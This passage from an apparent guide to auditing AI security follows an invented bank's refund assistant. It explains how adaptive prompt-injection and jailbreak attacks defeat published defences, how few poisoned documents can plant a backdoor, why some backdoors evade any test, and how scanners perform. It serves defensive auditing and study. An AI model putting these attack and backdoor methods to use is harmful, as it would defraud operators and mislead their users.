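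A separate copy of the assistant may lack a filter or permission that the real one has, so the auditor may want to repeat a few attacks on the live system. The testers can use their own customer accounts and ask for refunds of €1, while the bank watches the payments and is ready to stop them. The test emails should not contain real customers' details.

As part of the test, the testers should mark every message they send, and the bank should remove them all afterwards. A malicious email left in the mailbox could trigger another refund when the assistant next reads it. This bank also fine-tunes its model on old customer emails, so attack emails that reach the archive could end up in the training data and poison the next version of the model.

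### Grading the findings and checking the fixes

ETSI provides no scale for grading nonconformities in EN 304 223, so the parties should agree on one at the start. Certification bodies commonly separate major nonconformities, which cast doubt on whether a control works, from minor ones, such as an isolated lapse. The timer is a major nonconformity because it disabled the main protection against large losses. The two unrecorded prompt changes are minor because the bank had recorded the other 44. They would be major if one had removed a security instruction without anyone noticing.

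The untested PDF attachments are harder to grade. The bank tested version 3.2 before release, and ETSI does not require a test of every input route. Because no requirement was breached, the auditor can report only an observation, even though attachments may be more useful to an attacker than a gap in the audit trail. A reader who looks only at the nonconformities could therefore miss one of the assistant's largest weaknesses.

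The bank should be able to see the draft findings and correct factual mistakes. For example, it may have found approvals for some of the nine refunds in another system. But it should not be able to bargain a major finding down to a minor one.

For each nonconformity, the bank then writes a plan that names the cause, the repair, the person responsible and a deadline. The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to verify that the repair is at the right level (model, data or infrastructure) and that the provider retested the repaired model, under attack where relevant. The fault in the approval rule is in the payment software, so retraining the model would not fix it.

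The bank removes the timer in October and sends the auditor a screenshot, which shows that the setting was off when somebody took the picture. The auditor waits a month, samples another 60 larger refunds, including some from weekends, and finds that employees approved all of them. But one employee approved 40 refunds in two minutes on a Monday morning, which is too fast to have read the emails. The control now operates but may not stop much, and the bank may need weekend staff rather than another software change.

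A repair in October also does not change what happened between March and August, so the auditor should keep the nonconformity in the report and add that the bank has since removed the timer.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, and auditors in other fields have adopted them. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "in our opinion, the bank met this requirement". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and document review, and states the conclusion in negative form, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the bank failed to meet this requirement".

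The approval rule shows why this difference matters. In a limited engagement, the auditor might have read the rule, interviewed the manager and looked at five refunds. If all five had approvals, the auditor could truthfully have reported finding no sign of a failure. A customer might read that as a pass, although the auditor had done too little to find the timer.

An auditor can offer different levels of assurance for different requirements. Matching hashes and complete records can support a positive conclusion about component hashes, but resistance to attack is much harder to establish. Four successes in 500 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 2% for emails of the same kind, so the test does not establish that the rate is below the board's limit of 1%. Better attackers may also write different kinds of email. The auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance that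 the bank tested version 3.2 before release, but only limited assurance, or none, that fewer than 1% of attacks will succeed.

### Residual risk and the conclusion

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. If the assistant received 5,000 malicious emails in a year and 0.8% of them succeeded, as in the test, attackers would get 40 refunds. With the approval rule working and a limit of €100 on automatic payments, the bank would lose at most €4,000. With the timer in place, attackers who wrote at weekends could get up to €2,000 per refund, or €80,000 in total. The possible loss is twenty times as large with the timer, even though the attack success rate is the same.

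The bank owns the risk, so it decides whether to accept the remaining €4,000 a year. The auditor checks that someone with the authority to accept it did so, based on accurate figures. The bank must also disclose some of the remaining risk, because provision 5.1.3-2 of ETSI's standard requires developers to tell system operators about AI security threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. The auditor can therefore ask to see what the bank told its customers and refund staff about prompt injection.

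The conclusion should let a reader see what the auditor examined and how far the evidence goes. For the invented bank it might read:

> We examined version 3.2 of the assistant and the bank's controls from 1 March to 31 August against the "shall" provisions of EN 304 223. We found two major nonconformities, on human oversight and the incident plan, and two minor ones, on the audit trail and the review of changed settings. In our test, 4 of 500 malicious emails (0.8%) produced a refund, against the bank's own limit of 1%. We did not test PDF attachments, and the supplier did not let us examine how it trained the original model. We express no opinion on either, or on later versions.

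The bank could truthfully write "independently audited against EN 304 223" on its website without telling customers that the auditor had found two major nonconformities. The contract should therefore forbid the bank to advertise the audit unless it publishes at least the conclusion.

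## How can an auditor test defences against manipulated inputs?

The expert who tested the bank's assistant wrote 500 malicious emails in advance and sent them all. A real attacker could send one email, see what the assistant did, and use the response to write a better one, so the measured success rate of 0.8% is weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed.

For a classifier, testers look for evasion attacks, such as an altered photograph that a face recognition door lock accepts as an employee's. For a language model, they try prompt injections and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get content the model's owner has prohibited, such as help with making a weapon.

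### Why a fixed attack set is not enough

A fixed attack set is a list of inputs compiled before the test, often from attacks that worked on older models. A developer can block every input on the list, as with the laboratory's ten successful prompts, without stopping the same attacks in new wording.

Most real filters learn from examples instead of matching phrases, but they can still learn only what known attacks look like and miss new ones. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks the filter misses by studying the defence, or by trying inputs and watching the responses.

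Researchers first learned from image classifiers that a defence can make a model look robust when it is not. The standard attack calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error. Some defences make the gradient useless, so this attack fails, but images that fool the model still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

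Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke seven defences from a single leading conference. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on thirteen more. That same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined several attacks into a standard package, AutoAttack, and retested more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, all but one did worse than their developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

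The result also depends on which changes the tester allows. A test might limit the change to any single pixel, or the total change across the image. Talluri tested ten image classifiers that developers had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. When he also tested them under other kinds of limit and took each model's worst result, the share of images classified correctly under attack fell by an average of 23.5 percentage points. An auditor should therefore check that the permitted changes match the threat model. For example, a test limited to faint changes would miss a sticker on a road sign, which is a large change to a small area.

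### "The Attacker Moves Second"

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), most developers of language model defences tested them on old lists of attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier bypassed all eight defences they examined, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

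Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work from four families:

- gradient-based attacks, adapted from those on image classifiers;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successes;
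- search, where a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts;
- human red teaming, through an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives an example of each type of defence.

| Type of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
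| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| A separate detector | PIGuard classifies inputs as safe or unsafe | 71%; above 90% for three other detectors |
| A check the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON runs the model again with a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how MELON worked |

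On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded. Even so, the automated attack missed weaknesses that people found.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences in different ways. They also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

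The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks isn't always so wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. On one small language model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

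By autumn 2026, some models seemed able to resist human attackers. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed less than 1% of the time when testers replayed attacks from a public competition, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. But replayed attacks are fixed, so the researchers, from Google DeepMind, built an adaptive attacker to test whether the models were really secure.

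The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two. Each agent writes injections, tries them on the target model and sees how close they came to working. The agents share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent has at most 20 tries per scenario, so the group has at most 320.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools for a user. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker hides text in the booking system's reply. The attack succeeds if the assistant records a particular set of health measurements, which is unrelated to the booking. The researchers chose mostly harmless goals like this because a model that refuses to steal a password may be responding to the harmful request, without being any better at ignoring instructions that don't come from the user.

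The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the attack succeeded when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacking model in the study.

| Model under attack | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
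| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to attack than the other models, so developers have made progress. But a stronger attacker could undo much of it, and attackers can also use the models that developers use for defence.

The researchers switched off the protections that Google normally places around its Gemini models, so the results describe the models and not the products customers use. In a separate test with those protections on, a weaker version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 older scenarios within 25 tries. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the protections helped.

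### Checking a developer's test report

An auditor who receives a developer's test report can use these studies to judge whether the attacks were strong enough.

The auditor should report what the attacker knew about the defence. Knowing how MELON worked raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. Seeing the target's reasoning can also help. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' comparisons, an attacker failed in all 100 scenarios when it could not read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, but succeeded in eight when it could. The auditor should include a result for an informed attacker even if the developer objects that outsiders would not have this information, because employees change jobs, documents leak, and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error.

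The attack budget is just as important. The auditor should look for the number of tries, computing power and working time, and compare them with the threat model. Increasing the tries from 150 to 320 raised successes against Gemini 4 Argon from 13 to 34. At the bank's API limit of 60 requests a minute, someone using a retailer's account could make 320 tries in under six minutes.

An attacker may also use what it learns from one victim against the next. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by letting attacking agents add each successful strategy to a shared collection. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, successes within 150 tries rose from 65 to 95 out of 100 when the agents could build the collection from scratch. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), however, uses deceptive pop-ups to test assistants that browse websites. It gives the attacker ten rounds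 per page and discards what the attacker learned before the next page. This makes the pages easier to compare but leaves out an advantage that a real attacker would have.

Budgets can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second got only one answer per request. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. In their own experiment, just repeating ordinary harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge of success.

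The auditor should check that the testers used more than one attack method and included skilled people who knew about the defence and had enough time to work on it. A failed gradient attack may only mean that the defence masks gradients, and an automated search may miss something a person would try. An afternoon of testing by the engineers who built the filter has some value, but they may miss the same attacks they missed when building it.

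Somebody also has to check which attacks really worked. Nasr and colleagues reviewed their successful attacks by hand because automated judges can themselves be fooled. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge still reports success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. An auditor comparing two products should therefore ask how often the judge misses successful attacks and how often it reports false ones for each product.

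A defence can also stop attacks by making the assistant less useful, for example by having it refuse to read any email. The report should give the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes with the defence on, both during an attack and without one. Talluri cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks normally but only 45% under prompt injection. The bank's filter blocked 310 of 500 malicious emails, but the auditor also needs to know how many genuine ones it blocks. If it stopped 2% of 50,000 genuine emails, 1,000 of them would go unanswered.

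Finally, the auditor should test the whole system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A test of the model alone would have missed this protection. But a filter on answers would not stop the bank's assistant from paying a refund, so the auditor has to test the protection against the harm in the threat model.

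### What a clean result can show

If the bank improves its filter and a new test produces no successes in 300 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be above zero. At a success rate of *p*, the probability of no successes in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1% and is lower for any higher *p*, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound. Kaur uses the exact formula to calculate an upper bound of 0.57% for 520 attempts with no successes.

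A rate of 1% per attempt may still be too high. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that probability below 5%, the bank would need a rate of about 0.05% or less per attempt. The auditor would need roughly 5,800 attempts without a success to show this at the same level of confidence.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Testers may have written 30 basic emails and made ten versions of each. If the filter recognises one version, it will probably recognise the other nine. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each email and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises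 to roughly 1.9%. If all ten versions always gave the same result, the test would count as only 30 attempts, with an upper bound of about 10%. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no successes, because every result is the same, so they have to justify their value for it in some other way.

Kaur counts an adaptive attack campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 emails and uses each response to improve the next. A second trial would need a fresh start, for example with another expert who hasn't seen the first one's notes. A developer who reports 100 failed attempts from a single campaign as 100 independent trials greatly overstates the evidence.

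One failed campaign can be informative if the attackers are good at telling weak systems from strong ones. The auditor can check this with a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable. In Kaur's example, a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against a weak one. If it instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, it would succeed more often overall, but it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against a weak one, so a failure would be much weaker evidence of security.

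The upper bound also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If all 300 attempts put the malicious text in the body of an email, the result is not evidence about PDF attachments. The attacker's skill matters too. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker against Gemini 4 Argon, the attack failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 tries. The formula gives an upper bound of about 3% of scenarios. With Argon itself as the attacker and the same number of tries, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios. The 3% bound was correct only for scenarios like these with the weaker attacker.

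### Certified robustness

An auditor who has a mathematical guarantee doesn't need to sample attacks. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established randomised smoothing as a way to calculate such a guarantee for an image classifier.

The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier gives the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the top answer has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. The other answers then have a combined probability of at most 1 − *p*, so the runner-up's probability is also at most 1 − *p*.

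If an attacker changes the image slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap a lot, so the probability of the top answer can't fall very far. For a change of size *d*, it remains at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The top answer keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which is true for every change smaller than the radius:

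*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. No attack that changes the image by less than 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge.

The size of the change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread a change of 1.16 evenly across them could alter each by only about 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels that changed each value by 0.5 would have a length of about 17, far outside the radius, so the certificate would give no guarantee against it.

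A larger *σ* doesn't necessarily help, because the extra noise makes the image harder to recognise, which reduces *p*. With *σ* = 1 and *p* = 0.8, the radius is only about 0.84.

The tester also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of noisy copies. If 100 copies all give the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least about 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when *σ* is 0.5. Certifying a radius of 1.16 would take more copies. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of copies and the confidence level as well as the radius.

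The guarantee covers a particular input and does not show that the answer is correct. A smoothed classifier could consistently mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The useful figure is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and can certify at a stated radius. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the company uses smoothing in the test but switches it off in the product to save computing time, the certificate does not cover the product. Certification software can also contain mistakes. Talluri cites research that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

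### How far certificates reach for language models

Text is harder to certify than images because a program can add a tiny amount of normally distributed noise to a pixel's brightness, but there is no natural way to do this to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason for instead hiding random parts of the prompt from the model's attention.

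The SmoothLLM defence changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always stops working once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests of two known attack methods, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore uses a weaker assumption, that the attack will usually fail, and calculates a probability that the defence works.

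This is more realistic, but the calculation now depends on how known attacks behave. An attack that relies on a strange string of symbols may fail after a few typing errors, whereas a persuasive story would probably survive them. If an attacker finds a method that survives more changes than the tested attacks did, the calculated probability no longer applies. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, including for models that testers can only query. An auditor given such a guarantee should ask which assumptions about the attack it depends on and whether anyone has tried to violate them.

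A more basic difference from images is that a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any original input. An attacker who alters a stop sign usually wants people to keep seeing a stop sign, so it makes sense to examine small changes to the original image. But a guarantee for prompts that differ by ten characters from a given one doesn't cover an attacker who writes a new prompt from scratch. In 2026, certificates based on smoothing can support narrow claims about language models, but not a general claim that a model resists jailbreaks or prompt injection.

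Guarantees about what a system can do may be more useful than guarantees about what a model will write. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on what injected text can authorise. In its tests, the defence stopped 94% of fixed injections from affecting the model's answers, and all 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action failed. Those 12 failures alone would be consistent with a success rate as high as 22%, but the proof and a check of every case in the formal model are much stronger evidence.

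The bank's approval rule for larger refunds can work similarly if the payment software enforces it regardless of what the model writes. The auditor has to confirm that it does, because a proof about the written rule would not have revealed the timer. Attackers could still collect smaller refunds, so the bank also needs to test the model.

### Tools that map test results to standards

Running all these tests by hand takes a long time, and the auditor must then connect the results to the audit criteria. Auto-ART, an open-source tool that Talluri released in April 2026, is meant to automate both tasks. It contains more than 50 attacks, screens models for signs of gradient masking, runs the attacks and produces a report that links the results to seven frameworks, including EN 304 223, Article 15 of the AI Act and OWASP's list of risks for language models.

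The quick screening could save auditors time. It took about 12 seconds of computing per model, compared with about 360 seconds for the full AutoAttack package, and ranked ten models in a similar order. All ten were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small images. Auto-ART also includes attacks on language models, but Talluri reports no experiment testing whether it can find weaknesses in a system like the bank's assistant.

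Talluri reports that the screening detects 92% of cases of gradient masking, but this figure comes from 12 known cases, and he chose the detection threshold to reach it on those same cases. The screening could perform much worse on new models. Talluri's abstract also gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 percentage points, but the results section gives it as 11.2. The larger figure is the fall from the usual single measure to the worst case.

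A more serious problem with Auto-ART's overall security score is that it can hide an attack that always works. The score gives 40% of the weight to ordinary accuracy, 40% to the average failure rate of the attacks, and 20% to certified robustness. Suppose nine attacks never work on one classifier but a tenth always does, while all ten work 10% of the time on another. If the two classifiers are otherwise equal, they get the same score, although anyone who knows the tenth attack can fool the first one every time. Talluri himself warns that averages hide the worst case, so an auditor should use the separate results and ignore the score.

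The mapping to standards takes 0.3 seconds, whatever the size of the model. It links a result to a relevant requirement, but EN 304 223 sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and the mapping cannot supply one. Auto-ART blocks deployment if more than 5% of certain attacks on AI agents succeed, but that limit is the tool's own and does not come from the standard.

A mapping also has to be accurate and up to date. Talluri says in one place that NIST's guidance on generative AI has 13 risk categories and more than 400 actions, and in another that it has 12 categories and more than 200 actions. He also gives August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, but the July 2026 amendment postponed those duties. An auditor should check each mapped requirement against the original document before using it in a report.

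Auto-ART is most useful for repeating known attacks after every change to a system and recording the results. A successful attack gives the auditor a failure that others can reproduce. If none succeeds, the auditor still needs someone to study that system's defence and design an attack against it.

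## How can an auditor check for poisoned data, backdoors and data leakage?

A tester who sends the bank's assistant a malicious email can see at once whether it pays a refund, but a backdoor has no visible effect until somebody sends its trigger.

Suppose the supplier's model approves any refund when an email contains a particular sequence of three words, each of which the attacker picked from a list of 10,000 words. There are a trillion possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. The upper bound calculated from a test with no successes doesn't help either, because an attacker chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to type.

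Data leakage can be just as hard to detect. If the assistant writes an account number, a tester who doesn't know what was in the training data can't tell whether the number is invented or belongs to a customer.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker does not need to control a large share of the training data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received more training text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean ones, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

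The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016%.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

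The study has important limits. It tested no model above 13 billion parameters, so 250 poisoned documents is not a universal threshold. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that makes an assistant misuse its tools in a particular situation might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

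Even so, an auditor should be wary of any rule that limits untrusted data to a percentage. A limit of 0.1% would allow 260 million unchecked tokens in the largest model's training data, about 600 times as many as the poisoned documents contained. Reading a sample won't help much either. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the training data would contain 260 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

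### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors can go undetected no matter how much an auditor tests the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company keeps a secret key, and the model looks normal to anyone without it. Anyone with the key can work out a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that makes the model approve it.

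"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results. The first applies when the auditor can only query the model. An attacker can then hide a backdoor in any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. Finding even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ would be as hard as forging a signature, which cryptographers assume no efficient program can do.

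In the second result, the auditor also has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but rigs the random numbers that the method starts from. To tell the rigged numbers from honest ones, the auditor would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe are intractable. This proof covers only two kinds of simple model, those using a method called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also stresses that the stronger guarantee applies to a specific construction, while the weaker one can be achieved for any type of model.

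If the assumptions hold, no number of queries alone can show an auditor that an untrusted supplier's model has no backdoor. Nor can any scanner catch every backdoor in every type of model. But the proofs don't show that real attackers use such backdoors, and a scanner may still find cruder ones. The auditor can also examine how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers for training, or that the supplier could prove it ran the agreed method correctly. Such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it is much harder to arrange when the supplier also designs the method.

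*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If a model learns a trigger rule from examples the attacker labelled "trigger" or "not trigger", a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

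The result depends on the defender having the model's weights and a good set of examples that trigger the backdoor. An auditor rarely has such examples before an attack, so the result is more useful to investigators after one. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who tampers with the random numbers, edits the weights directly or designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

### Records, signatures and access

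Since tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor, the auditor should look for opportunities to plant one, starting with the record of where the training data came from. This record should identify the exact copy of the data, with its download date and hash, which is more than ETSI requires. The name of a reputable source isn't enough, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. If someone later discovers that a page was poisoned on a certain day, the developer can use the record to work out which models were trained on it.

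The auditor can recalculate the hashes to check that nobody changed the data between download and training. This works only if the people who can edit the data cannot also edit the list of hashes, because otherwise an attacker could replace both. A digital signature on a dataset or model file gives better protection because it shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. Neither a signature nor a matching hash shows that the file was clean to begin with, so the auditor should also ask what the supplier checked before signing and who can use the key.

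A model file can also carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this risk from a backdoor in the weights. A malware scanner looks for harmful code, so a clean scan is not evidence that the weights are free of backdoors.

The auditor should also check who can change the training data. The bank fine-tunes its assistant on old customer emails, so anyone with an account can add to that data, and one person could easily send 250 emails. The auditor can check whether the bank limits how many training emails come from one customer. The auditor should then compare the list of staff and contractors who can edit the data with the log of edits, and try to make a change from an account that lacks permission. These checks don't cover the supplier's original model, whose training the bank's auditor was not allowed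 to examine.

### How well do backdoor scanners work?

For a model like the supplier's, the auditor can at least run a scanner. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Microsoft developed for language models. It needs the model's weights, but the auditor doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner exploits this. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. It then picks out recurring fragments and tries them as triggers. A likely trigger makes the model's answers more predictable and different from its usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers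 with and without each of the ten best candidates.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase, and 5 of the 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. Even at a rate of 5%, a company that scanned 1,000 clean models would have about 50 false alarms to investigate.

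The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But this tolerance varies between models. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact phrase. In the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, most phrases that resembled the trigger already failed to set off the backdoor.

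The researchers made 45 of the 47 models, using the same two backdoor designs throughout, so the detection rate may not hold for other designs. They also retested two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than the scanners' developers had claimed. The researchers have an interest in this result because they were testing rivals to their own scanner, and some figures for BAIT don't fit the stated number of models. For example, no whole number out of 12 gives 92.3%.

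*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model will reveal its poisoned examples. Its test model had a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This suggests that the first step of Microsoft's scanner may fail when the trigger is a topic, although the paper did not test the complete scanner.

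Other methods show a similar fall in performance on harder cases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) finds triggers from the weights without running the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares its detector with older ones that look for unusual activity inside a model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the situation that triggers a backdoor when they already knew the resulting behaviour.

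| Method | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the weights, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors | Found none of 16 when the attacker adapted to the search |
| Two older activity detectors, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* | AUROC above 0.94 for a simple trigger | Close to guessing for a trigger that depended on context |
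| Search for the triggering situation, by Qin and colleagues | Worked on toy backdoors | Failed in more realistic settings |

The newer detector in the second row did much better, with near-perfect results on the context-dependent trigger. The search of the weights used small models and, like defences against prompt injection, failed against an adaptive attacker. Evading the search barely weakened the backdoor, which still worked every time in the eight models that the researchers had disguised with random noise.

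An operator can also screen prompts while the system is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. In tests, it rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts that contained a trigger and 3.4% of 12,475 clean ones. At that rate, it would reject about 1,700 of the bank's 50,000 genuine emails.

If a scanner finds a trigger that works, the auditor has strong evidence, because others can test the same trigger. The auditor still has to find out where the trigger came from, since a clean model can learn an accidental shortcut that behaves like a backdoor. If the scanner finds nothing, the auditor should report which scanner they used and which kinds of backdoor it can detect. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one of several defences.

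### Planting harmless markers

An auditor can test the bank's data checks by planting fake complaint letters for them to catch. Suppose the auditor writes 60 letters, each containing the name of a street that doesn't exist. Forty repeat the name in an odd place, as a crude attacker might, and 20 read like ordinary letters. The auditor sends some through the customer mailbox and adds others to the bank's copy of the public collection. A senior manager knows about the trial, but the team that checks the data doesn't.

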